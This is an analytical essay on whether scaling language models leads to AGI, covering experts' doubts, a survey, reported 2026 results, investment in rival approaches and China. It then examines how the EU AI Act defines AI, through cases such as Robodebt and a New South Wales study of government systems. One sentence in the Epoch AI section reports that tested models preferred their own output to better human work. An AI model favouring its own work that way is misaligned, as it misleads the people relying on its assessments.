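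Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the neurosymbolic startup Unreasonable Labs, has a related worry. He told Transformer that an LLM is like a very dense net, and that more data and parameters shrink the holes without closing them. Once training ends, the network is fixed, so in his view it can recombine what it has stored but cannot add new concepts. In an early demonstration, his company's platform suggested a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing for a sheet that had to be strong, flexible and light. Transformer's writer and editor got a similar answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary LLM, so the demonstration does not show that LLMs have the limit Cao describes.

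### Judging by results

Many other people judge these systems by what they do. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network trained to predict text accurately has to learn about the world that produced the text. For example, to finish the sentence in which a detective names the murderer, a model would do best to work out who did it. Hinton has argued similarly, saying that prediction is a plausible account of how the brain learns.

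Sutskever has also given the critics some of their better support, saying in 2025 that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. He seems to believe both that LLMs understand something and that making them bigger will not be enough.

People who judge AI by its results rather than by how it works inside now often use the term "jagged intelligence", meaning that a system does very well on some problems and fails on others that look easier. The Yale Review describes tests by Apple researchers who added irrelevant facts to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them smaller than average. The answer is 190 regardless of the kiwis' size, but in 2025 every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on such problems.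 *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI" after asking it to do things such as start a profitable business and do original academic research.

### The AAAI survey

The most quoted evidence that experts doubt scaling is a survey of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) community. AAAI (2025) published it with a report by 24 experienced researchers on the future of the field. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up existing AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

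The survey had 475 respondents. About 67 per cent worked mainly in universities, 19 per cent worked in corporate research, and about 20 per cent were students. North Americans made up 53 per cent. The respondents were volunteers from one society, which symbolic researchers had once dominated. The sample probably leans towards people with reasons to doubt the dominant method, though nobody has measured by how much.

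Respondents also chose which topics to answer, which can make minority views look like majority ones. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other embodied AI. The Decoder reports that over 60 per cent of researchers thought human-like reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic. That figure was 61.8 per cent of those who answered the reasoning questions, so only about a third of all respondents expressed the view. News reports also applied the 76 per cent figure to all 475 respondents, which may be wrong for the same reason.

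The survey's AGI question covered current AI approaches in general, but Barfield's AFP report, *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI*, described it as a question about scaling LLMs. A respondent could also doubt scaling alone and still expect scaling plus a few new ideas to succeed. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, gives about a 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, although his company spends heavily on scaling.

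The survey is decent evidence that many academic researchers did not believe the simplest version of the companies' plan in early 2025. It is weaker as a forecast, because respondents had no agreed test for AGI and answered before the results of 2026. The Decoder reports that 70 per cent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, and 82 per cent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies developed.

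### What the systems of late 2026 can do

By late 2026 AI systems were solving major open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model that Brockman linked to the "AGI era", reports that the model had already helped to solve long-standing problems. Astra also scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of problems that go up to research level.

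Bigger results followed. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that, in papers dated 4 December 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the main result. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof that the fastest way to multiply two large grids of numbers, each with n rows and n columns, takes a number of steps that grows as n to the power 2.25. Many specialists had expected the power to be 2.

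Results from ordinary office work look quite different. The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say they grade the models by the standards they expect of people. In October the leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65 per cent.

The next month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on six models. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They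 also preferred their own output to better human work.

Epoch is one small employer with demanding standards, so its results do not show how models would do in a typical job. But they show that models able to prove theorems still lack the judgement a junior researcher needs. They are also evidence against the claim that a system has reached AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it.

The proofs show that a system that began by learning to predict text can produce correct results that no person had found, including one that contradicted what specialists expected. (OpenAI's unreleased models presumably descend from its language models, as Astra does.) The objection that such a system "only predicts the next word" therefore puts no useful limit on what it can do. Cao can still say that the models recombine existing concepts, but if recombination is enough to solve famous open problems, his objection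 matters much less to anyone deciding what to fund. Hannas and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that methods such as step-by-step reasoning had improved LLMs without giving them a core "reasoning engine". If LLMs still lack one, they produced these proofs without it.

The proofs neither strengthen nor weaken Bender's claim about meaning, because a formal proof is a string of symbols that Lean can check without any information about what they refer to. Mathematics may be the subject where a machine's success by handling form alone should least surprise someone with Bender's views.

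Lean also complicates the argument about symbols, because it is a symbolic program of the kind Newell and Simon would have recognised. The AAAI panel stresses that such tools guarantee correct conclusions, while an LLM's reasoning is only plausible. A neural network that finds a proof and a symbolic program that checks it together form a neurosymbolic system of sorts. But the network did the hard part, finding the proof, which is more than symbolic AI's supporters usually expected of it.

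Chollet's test has had the most direct answer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the version of his puzzles in which a system has to interact with an unfamiliar environment. According to MindStudio, the team behind the test called this a real step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence. The team credited the success and said what it showed, so it was not simply changing its standard after the test was passed. The score shows that these systems can cope with unfamiliar puzzles, but not that they learn as efficiently as people, who attempt the same puzzles without first reading much of the internet.

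LeCun's claim is harder to test than it sounds. Neither the proofs nor Epoch's office tasks involve acting in the physical world. His claim is also about systems trained "on language alone", or improved "just by scaling", and current systems are neither. Companies train them on images and sound as well as text, and then use reinforcement learning, for example by giving a model coding or mathematics problems, checking its answers automatically and rewarding the correct ones. Transformer credits much of the recent progress to reinforcement learning. If such a system reached human-level ability, LeCun could reasonably say that it was no longer just an LLM, and his opponents could just as reasonably call it an LLM with extra training. Testing his claim therefore requires agreeing beforehand on what counts as an LLM.

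### The money behind scaling and its rivals

Hannas and colleagues cite an *Economist* estimate that venture capitalists put more than $36 billion into generative AI in 2023, over twice as much as in 2022. Not all of that went to LLMs, since generative AI includes image and video systems. The figure leaves out what large companies spent from their own revenue on data centres, so the total for scaling was probably much higher. TechSpot quotes remarks to *New Scientist* in which Stuart Russell, who contributed to the AAAI report, criticised the "vast investments in scaling".

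Companies founded on the view that LLMs are not enough have also raised large sums, all of which Transformer reports:

| Company | Leading figure | Main approach | Amount raised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models | $1.03 billion |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models | $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion |
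| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | Neurosymbolic AI | $13.5 million |

These add up to about $3.35 billion. Amazon alone had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, about fifteen times as much. The comparison understates spending on other approaches, because the companies that scale LLMs also fund some of them. Google DeepMind announced plans in 2025 for large models that simulate the world, and Meta later hired the researcher who had been leading that work. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, to look for new designs.

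LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), is the clearest case for asking whether investors acted on the argument or on the founders' reputations. It raised its seed funding in March 2026, when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Investors valued it at $3.5 billion, not counting the money they put in. It had no product for them to judge and no plans to generate revenue.

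In Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), Denis Barrier explains why his firm, Cathay Innovation, became one of AMI's lead investors. He calls world models a fundamental shift in how AI understands reality. He also says that the firm had backed AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, for years at an earlier company, Nabla, and that their first discussion of AMI "wasn't a pitch" but a conversation between partners who trusted each other. Press releases are promotional, but the emphasis on a long relationship seems informative, because an investor who wanted to look far-sighted about technology had no need to mention it.

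The other sums suggest that reputation mattered a great deal. Silver led the work on AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and beat the leading chess program, and Li created the ImageNet collection on which AlexNet was tested. Cao also believes that LLMs are not enough, but he is much less famous, and he raised about one seventy-sixth of what AMI did. That could also be because symbolic methods need far less computing power, or because investors think his approach is worse. Odyssey, a world-model company, raised $310 million without a famous scientist in charge, though it already had working models to show.

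An investor could think that LLMs would very probably win and still buy a stake in LeCun's company, AMI. It was worth about $4.5 billion, including the new money. If success would make it worth $450 billion, a one per cent chance of success would be enough to break even, ignoring dilution from later fundraising. Nvidia, which invested in AMI, sells chips to companies on both sides and would gain whichever approach succeeded.

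The label may also have attracted money. LeBrun predicted in March 2026 that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding". DARPA's applicants had the same incentive to describe their proposals as third-wave AI. The term "world model" is loose enough to allow this. People also call Google's Genie 3 a world model, but it generates the pixels of an environment that an AI system can explore for a few minutes, while LeCun's design avoids predicting pixels. Investors in world models therefore do not necessarily side with LeCun.

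Some of these companies will also need scaling. Cameron compares current world models to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and followed with a model more than a hundred times larger. Improving world models will take far more data. The best data is first-person video of ordinary tasks, so startups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. LeCun and Cameron dispute what a network should learn from, but they don't dispute that it will need a lot of data.

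Hannas and colleagues argue that companies that sell LLMs have already made it harder for American academics to pursue other approaches. This is plausible, given what computing power costs and how many researchers have moved to companies. The $3.35 billion is compatible with their claim, because almost all of it went to well-known people who had left universities or large companies to found startups.

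### Other routes in China

William Hannas, who was the CIA's senior expert on openly available Chinese sources, and his colleagues investigated whether China was pursuing a wider range of approaches to AI than the United States. They collected government plans, academic papers and public statements by leading scientists, and found plenty of scepticism about LLMs. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), compared China's progress with LLMs to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences holds that only systems that mirror the structure of the human brain can achieve meaningful AI.

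Both men run laboratories that pursue other approaches, so they had something to gain from saying this. Tang Jie, who founded the LLM company Zhipu, was milder. He thought scaling still had a long way to go but would not by itself guarantee general AI, and he wanted models that were "embodied in the world". His doubts deserve more weight because his company sells the technology.

The academic papers are weaker evidence than the statements. The team found 78 papers published since 2021, dropped 15 as off topic, and picked 24 of the rest as examples of Chinese research on the weaknesses of LLMs. Several of the 24 are about better ways to prompt or fine-tune language models, which any LLM company would want. The papers show that Chinese researchers know about the problems, but a search of American research would have turned up similar work.

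Chinese authorities do support routes to general AI other than large models. In May 2023 the city of Beijing published a plan for general AI. Four of its five relevant items concerned large models, and the fifth called for "new paths", including brain-inspired systems and robots that learn by acting. In April 2024 the city's Haidian district issued a three-year plan for embodied AI, although more than 90 companies there were developing large models. Hannas and colleagues write that "significant resources" go to the alternatives but give no totals, so their study does not show whether China spends a larger share on them than the United States does.

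They compare such support to China's early investment in solar panels, which led to its dominance of that market. The analogy is weak, because companies already knew how to make solar panels and needed to make them cheaply, whereas nobody knows which alternative to LLMs would work, if any. DeepSeek, China's best-known recent success, also builds LLMs. In a later report on AI in Wuhan, CSET credits the company with reaching prominence using less time and computing power than its rivals. A commentary in Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) claimed in May that leading researchers were quietly abandoning scaling. Astra's results four months later make that claim look premature.

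Chinese officials may also like other approaches to AI for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Hannas and colleagues point out that LLMs are hard to censor because nobody can fully inspect how they work. Zhu promises systems guided by internal values, which would appeal to a government that wants AI to follow the Party's values. A ministry could fund his research for that reason even if it expected LLMs to be more capable.

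According to Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, BIGAI began in 2020 with backing from the Beijing government and the national science ministry. That was two years before ChatGPT, so disappointment with chatbots cannot have been the original reason for the funding.

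## Which software the law counts as AI, and the harmful software it leaves out

Legislators have more need to define AI than investors, who can fund both LLMs and their rivals without deciding which of them is intelligent. Companies and officials have to be able to tell which programs a law applies to. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models but otherwise applies only to software that meets its definition of an "AI system".

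Most of the Act's detailed duties apply to AI systems with uses that lawmakers classed as high-risk. These uses include choosing among job applicants, assessing students, deciding who gets public benefits, and some work in policing, border control and the courts. Developers of these systems must manage risks, use good data, document how the system works, make human oversight possible and monitor the system after release. Software that doesn't count as an AI system is exempt from these duties, whatever people use it for.

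Classifying software as AI can make it more expensive. According to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021), the original proposal would have added administrative costs of around 10 per cent of a high-risk system's value, or about €100,000 on a €1 million project.

### The 2021 draft and two test cases

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act defined an AI system as software that uses at least one of a list of techniques to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives that people have set. The list covered machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as expert systems; and statistics, search and optimisation. It included both sides of the old dispute between connectionism and symbolic AI, along with many statistical methods that neither side had claimed as its own. According to AlgorithmWatch's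 *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope of the AI Act* (2021), even a spreadsheet with a statistical formula could have qualified.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that investigates automated systems, says the Commission began to retreat within months. During the summer, Commission staff told people who ran public-sector systems that a program was AI only if humans did not influence its rules, and that expert systems therefore did not count, although the draft listed them. In October a Commission press officer told AlgorithmWatch that a program counted as AI when "a mathematical or algorithmic specification is intractable". That seems to mean a program is AI when nobody can write down the rule it follows.

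AlgorithmWatch asked how this applied to a program at the AMS, Austria's public employment agency. The program scored unemployed people on how employable they were, which helped the agency decide who should get training. It weighted about a dozen facts about each person, such as gender, age and nationality. The weights came from regression, a statistical method that chooses them to best fit past outcomes. If women in the records found work less often than otherwise similar men, being a woman would lower the score. AlgorithmWatch had reported in 2019 that the program discriminated against women, and the agency was no longer using it by late 2021.

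The press officer would not give a final opinion, but he said that the Austrian program fell under the definition because a calculation, not a person, had produced its weights. That distinction is defensible because the program worked much like a response unit in Rosenblatt's perceptron, which also added up weighted signals and got its weights from examples.

AlgorithmWatch contrasted the Austrian score with the software that calculates welfare payments at CNAF, the French family benefits agency. That software consists of millions of lines of code in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. People wrote all its rules, so by the press officer's reasoning it is not AI. AlgorithmWatch had found that the software could automatically create debts that recipients did not owe.

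If the reason for regulating AI is that people cannot check how it reaches a decision, the press officer's test classifies both programs wrongly. A dozen weights would fit on one page, and a critic could point to the weight for being a woman. Few people could read millions of lines of old code to find out why a family owed money. CNAF also had a program that gave recipients a "risk score", officially to find people who needed help, and AlgorithmWatch could not find out whether it used machine learning. Outsiders cannot easily enforce a definition that depends on the method when only the agency knows the method.

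### Why governments wanted a narrower law

In the autumn of 2021, the Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate laws, collected written comments on the draft. Denmark objected that the definition covered common statistical systems that had been "around for decades" and should not count as AI (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021). It wanted the law to require some autonomy and to state that codified rules, which turn defined inputs into defined outputs, are not AI. Bulgaria, in its own paper for the Council, suggested defining AI as a system that "displays intelligent behaviour", which would have left the courts to decide what counts as intelligent.

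In its comments in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Ireland warned about the burden on "ordinary automated processes that do not actually involve AI". Ireland was assuming the answer, since the definition was supposed to settle which processes involve AI.

The Netherlands had a better argument, which did not depend on what intelligence is. In a Council of the EU compilation (2021) of comments from 17 governments, it warned that a broad definition, a long list of techniques and broadly described high-risk areas could together cover programs that posed little risk to anyone's rights, overburden small organisations and stifle innovation. This partly answers the objection that a broad definition adds no burden because only high-risk uses carry duties. But lawmakers could also address the Dutch concern by describing those uses more carefully, and to some extent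 they did. The final Act exempts programs in many of the listed areas if they only do a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a human assessment, provided that they do not profile people.

The Dutch government knew how much damage automated decisions could do, because it had resigned in January 2021 over a scandal in which they were used to wrongly accuse parents of benefit fraud. About 26,000 parents were accused, according to the law article *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation*. A narrower Act might still have covered that case. The algorithms involved were advanced and able to learn, according to *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?* (Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues, 2025).

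Seven national AI industry associations also called the definition too broad in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). One of them, AI Austria, also argued in its own statement that the law's duties should not depend only on the technology. It reasoned that a company could build something the Act prohibited without using any listed technique, so products with the same effect should be regulated the same way. The two positions are compatible because a program's technique is a poor guide to both its cost and its danger. A list of techniques can therefore be too long for someone worried about costs and still miss dangerous programs.

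In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council of the EU's meetings, proposed a compromise under which an AI system would have to work out how to achieve its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a progress report, explains that the change was meant partly to exclude traditional software "normally not considered as artificial intelligence". The AI effect made this an unstable standard for a law.

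AlgorithmWatch read the compromise as covering only machine learning, and thought that even the Austrian score would now fall outside the Act. It joined the digital rights group Access Now in calling on governments to change course, arguing in Access Now's *Protect people's rights, don't narrow down the scope of the AI Act!* (2021) that a system's impact on people matters, not the type of technology. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt planned to tell a December 2021 webinar that leaving out automated decision systems would be a grave mistake, according to a notice from LSTS, a research group in Brussels. She wanted the Act's quality controls to protect people from "crapware".

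The critics won part of the argument. The position that the Council of the EU announced in *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) dropped the separate category of statistical methods but kept logic- and knowledge-based methods beside machine learning. The final Act's binding articles list no techniques, though Recital 12, an explanatory passage, still names the two categories the Council kept.

### What "infers" means

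Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as "a machine-based system that is designed to ...". The system may adapt after release. It has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings.

The draft mentioned only objectives that people set. The new wording follows the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose staff explained that a system can acquire objectives that nobody wrote down. For example, a program whose only stated objective is to win at chess will learn the rules if it loses whenever it makes an illegal move.

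Most parts of the definition exclude very little software. In *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, the European Commission (2025) counts any kind of computer as a machine, including a quantum one. A program is autonomous enough if it produces an output by itself, even if a person has to type in the data. Adaptation after release is optional. Almost all software produces outputs that can influence something. The definition therefore separates AI from other programs almost entirely by requiring that an AI system "infers".

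The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring mainly to how developers build a system. In the usual sense of drawing a conclusion from evidence, a pocket calculator might infer a sum. A spam filter infers in the Commission's sense because its developers don't write the rule for spotting spam. They train the program on emails that people have labelled as spam or not, and it works out from them which features matter. It then applies what it has learned to new emails.

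Logic- and knowledge-based systems also qualify as AI, because they reason from facts and rules that human experts have encoded. The Commission's main example is an early expert system for medical diagnosis. But Recital 12 excludes programs that use "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". People wrote the rules of the medical expert systems too, so the two passages are hard to reconcile.

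The best way to reconcile them is probably to look at what decides the order of the steps. In an expert system, a component often called an inference engine chooses which rules to apply to each case, while an ordinary program follows its instructions in the order its programmer set. The designs differ, but a benefits agency could check eligibility with either and reach the same result for every applicant. The Commission also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the expert systems it counts as AI, which makes the line harder to find.

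### When a method is too familiar to count

The Commission also lists software that is not AI. The clearest category is basic data processing, such as a database that finds every customer who bought a product last month, or a dashboard that displays average sales. It also excludes simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average. It accepts that some of these predictors technically count as machine learning, but leaves them out "due to its performance", which apparently means that a basic statistical rule would perform equally well.

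"Classical heuristics" are rules of thumb that a program applies without learning from data. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves, assumes each player will choose the best one, and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula. Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by this kind of search, so it might not count as an AI system under the EU's definition. But the Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that do count.

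The most disputed exclusion concerns mathematical optimisation. The Commission leaves out systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". It concedes that these systems can infer, but thinks they do not go beyond basic data processing. It says one sign of this could be that a system "has been used in consolidated manner for many years".

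The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) attacked these passages in February 2025, when the first version of the guidelines appeared, and the Commission kept them in the July version. The ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) makes three objections:

- Logistic regression is still AI when an agency uses it to make decisions about people. The Commission distinguishes between adjustments that improve a system's computing performance and adjustments to its decision-making model, and excludes only the first. A regression that helps decide who gets benefits involves the second.
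- The guidelines contradict the Act. Recital 12 treats the capacity to infer as something that goes beyond basic data processing, because it enables learning, reasoning or modelling. The Commission describes systems that can infer and yet do not go beyond basic data processing.
- Age and performance are strange reasons for deciding that a technique is not AI. How long people have used a system should be irrelevant.

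The second objection is the strongest, because the Commission can explain the Act but cannot change it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The first objection is a fair reading of an unclear text, but other careful readers disagree. Bello y Villarino and colleagues think the Commission is targeting systems that go beyond traditional techniques like regression. Shrishak (2025), in *EU's AI Act*, defends the ICCL's reading, but he works for the ICCL, so his agreement adds little support.

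The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, compares the "many years" test to the idea that AI is whatever computers still cannot do, and calls the test "hardly a principled basis" for a definition. If regulators applied it, a program could stop being AI once it had been in use long enough, even though its errors and effects on people had not changed.

The Austrian and French programs show how far the law's answer moved while the software stayed the same:

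| Source of the definition | Austrian job-seeker score | French benefits software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission's draft, April 2021 | AI, as a statistical method | Arguably AI, as logic-based software |
| Commission's press officer, October 2021 | AI, because a calculation set the weights | Not AI, because people wrote the rules |
| Council's compromise, November 2021, as AlgorithmWatch read it | Not AI | Not AI |
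| Commission's guidelines, July 2025 | Disputed | Probably not AI |

### Robodebt and Horizon

Linklaters suggests that the vagueness may not matter much in practice, because the Act's main duties cover a narrow set of uses and the sophisticated technology those uses need "will often clearly be an 'AI system'". But high-stakes uses do not always need sophisticated technology, and two of the worst scandals involving government software involved none.

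Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically sent debt notices to people on welfare, using income averaging. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights. The person seems to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, so the program calculates a debt for benefits the person was entitled to.

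The scheme issued about 433,000 faulty notices before the government scrapped it in 2020, according to *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation*, and a class action led to a settlement of A$1.2 billion. Its arithmetic was division and subtraction, which would count as basic data processing under the Commission's guidelines. An EU agency could therefore build the same system without any duties under the AI Act.

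Horizon was the accounting system in Britain's post offices from 1999. Faults in the software created false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office trusted the figures and prosecuted branch operators for theft, fraud and false accounting. Courts convicted hundreds of them, some went to prison, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash convictions. Bello y Villarino and colleagues list Horizon with Robodebt as evidence that simple automated systems can cause serious harm.

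Neither program needed sophisticated technology to do this damage. Robodebt applied a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people faster than officials could have done by hand, and Horizon gave courts and managers false figures that they believed. It is unclear whether AI legislation would have stopped either one. Officials chose the Robodebt calculation, and a compulsory risk assessment would have helped only if someone had been willing to act on it. Scandals also can't establish what share of dangerous software is simple, although they show that simple software can be dangerous.

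### A test on 163 government systems

Bello y Villarino and colleagues looked for an answer in the Australian state of New South Wales. The state's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, had commissioned a survey of automated decision-making, meaning software that makes or helps make decisions about people, whether or not it uses AI. The survey went to every state department, state agency and local council. Together with information the Ombudsman's office collected in early 2024, it identified 266 systems by name. The team excluded those that belonged to local councils and those that agencies had only planned or had stopped using, which left 163.

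New South Wales has had its own AI Assessment Framework since 2022. Agencies must use it to assess AI systems that may pose an elevated risk, and a system meets that description if it has any one of six features:

- It makes or directly influences an administrative decision.
- It triggers actions in the real world with more than a negligible effect.
- It works autonomously, or could produce harmful outputs without human action.
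- Its training or its outputs involve sensitive information.
- Its failure or misuse could harm someone.
- It does not explain its results well enough for people to understand them.

One researcher read each system's description and judged whether it met the state's test for elevated risk, whether it would be high-risk under the EU Act, and whether it was AI under the EU definition. The researcher made the three sets of judgements several weeks apart to avoid being influenced by earlier answers. The team used the EU definition of AI because the state's own was too loose to apply to short descriptions. For 113 systems, there was enough information to judge both whether they met the state's risk test and whether they were AI.

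| | Not AI under the EU definition | AI under the EU definition | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Potentially elevated risk | 29 | 20 | 49 |
| Not elevated risk | 34 | 30 | 64 |
| Total | 63 | 50 | 113 |

A rule that covers only AI would miss 29 of the 49 elevated-risk systems, or 59 per cent. AI made up 41 per cent of the elevated-risk systems and 47 per cent of the 64 systems without elevated risk. If AI were a good proxy for risk, its share would be much larger in the elevated-risk group.

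A regulator with time to check only 50 of the 113 systems would find about 22 elevated-risk systems on average by choosing at random, because 49 of the 113 have elevated risk. Checking the 50 AI systems would find 20. The difference is far too small to show that AI systems are safer, but it means that in this sample the AI label would not have helped the regulator find risky systems. This is more surprising because some of the six features, such as working autonomously and being hard to explain, should have pushed AI systems into the elevated-risk group.

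The conclusion is limited because every system in the sample helps make decisions that affect the public. AI status might be a better proxy among all software, most of which never affects anyone's rights. The study shows that asking whether a program is AI adds little once we know it helps make decisions about people.

The definition excludes a partly automated decision tree that helps determine the security classification of prison inmates. It also excludes RippleDown, which checks pathology orders and bills against a sequence of rules to find anomalies, and software that registers births automatically if the parents' submission passes every rule. The descriptions of more than 20 systems used phrases such as "rule-based" or "utilising business rules", which the team took to mean that the systems were not AI.

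This step is the weakest in the study. The Commission counts some rule-based systems as AI, and an agency's description of a few words is not enough to tell whether a program has an inference engine. RippleDown, for example, sounds much like the medical expert systems the Commission counts. If ten of the 29 turned out to be AI, the label would cover 30 of the 49 elevated-risk systems, or 61 per cent, although some of the lower-risk systems might also be reclassified. The exact proportions are therefore not very reliable. The more general finding, that a lot of consequential government software is not AI, would still hold if a fair number of systems were reclassified.

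The risk judgements are also uncertain. A second person rated 34 of the systems for elevated risk and agreed with the first on 18 of them, or 53 per cent, when guessing among the three possible answers would produce agreement about a third of the time. In 12 of the 16 disagreements, one of the two had answered "could not tell". They contradicted each other outright on only four systems, three of which were chatbots. Nobody double-checked the judgements about which systems were AI. The data also leave out police work, which is one of the EU's high-risk areas, because the police are outside the Ombudsman's remit.

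The study did not measure harm, and Bello y Villarino and colleagues stress that agencies may have built and monitored all 29 systems with great care. In most of the systems, a person makes the final decision. Projects without AI can still go through the state's general checks on digital projects, though these focus mainly on issues such as budgets and the risk of project failure.

### Rules that ignore the method

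According to Bello y Villarino and colleagues, the Canadian federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers all software that makes administrative decisions about clients or related assessments, whether it uses a neural network or a list of rules. They call the directive the standout exception among the frameworks they reviewed, and they believe it was the first to set stricter duties for riskier systems, an approach the EU later made famous.

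The Canadian rule stays manageable because it covers only federal bodies and leaves out systems still in testing. The EU Act also covers private companies, so it has more reason to limit the software it includes. A government can avoid regulating all ordinary business software by restricting either who must comply or which techniques count. Restricting who must comply keeps software like Robodebt within the rules. The Canadian rule would not obviously cover Horizon, which kept accounts and did not make administrative decisions about clients.

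Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies whatever technique the software uses. It restricts decisions that software makes about a person without human involvement, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that this is a prohibition with exceptions, so it protects people even if they do not object. The Commission's press officer noted that the GDPR already covered the Austrian score. People who favour a narrow AI Act can reasonably argue that rule-based software would still face some legal limits.

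But the exceptions are wide. A state can authorise fully automated decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards. Sweden has a general provision allowing them, and its Social Insurance Agency uses a rule-based system to decide around 65 to 71 per cent of parental benefit cases automatically. Article 22 also covers only decisions that software makes alone, while most of the New South Wales systems advise a human. Hildebrandt's notice describes the GDPR's protection as "both different and inadequate".

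The strongest reason for treating AI separately is that it may bring dangers that other software does not, because it can act autonomously, change its behaviour and be very hard to inspect. Bello y Villarino and colleagues accept that these features may deserve special attention, but reply that much of what a risk assessment covers applies equally to software that follows a list of rules. Both kinds of software can have errors in their data, produce unfair outcomes, and make mistakes that spread quickly because a machine makes them. An agency could assess these risks for every system that helps make decisions about people, and answer additional questions when the system uses machine learning.

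### The incentive to keep older methods

A law that applies only to AI gives people a reason to avoid AI, or to avoid calling their software AI. Daniel Leufer of Access Now told AlgorithmWatch that a definition limited to machine learning might push companies towards expert systems. That would work against the EU's stated aim of encouraging companies to use AI. Bello y Villarino and colleagues see the same problem in government, where classifying a program as AI creates extra work and invites outside scrutiny, so civil servants find it easier to decide that a doubtful case is not AI. The New South Wales framework tells officials to treat a program as AI when they are unsure, but the officials assess their own systems.

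The incentive probably matters most for programs like the Austrian score. A company that needs to recognise faces or translate speech will not go back to handwritten rules to save a tenth of the cost, because those rules would work too badly. But an agency that scores people on a dozen facts could stop using regression and have its officials set the weights. It could then argue that people alone had defined the rules and that the program was no longer AI. Job seekers would be no better protected from bias, and the scores might be less accurate. The "many years" test and a clause protecting some systems already in use give agencies further reasons to keep old software.

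Nobody has measured how often this happens. Weak evidence from New South Wales points the other way. In 2024, two years after the state's framework became compulsory, Bello y Villarino and colleagues found that the systems agencies were planning suggested AI was gradually being added to simple software through updates. However, the framework is much milder than the EU's rules. Agencies must consult the state's AI Review Committee about the riskiest systems, but the committee can only advise.

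The effect of the EU's Act will take longer to judge. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), reports that lawmakers postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, European developers and agencies can choose between machine learning and handwritten rules without having to meet those duties.

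## Legal thresholds for the most capable systems

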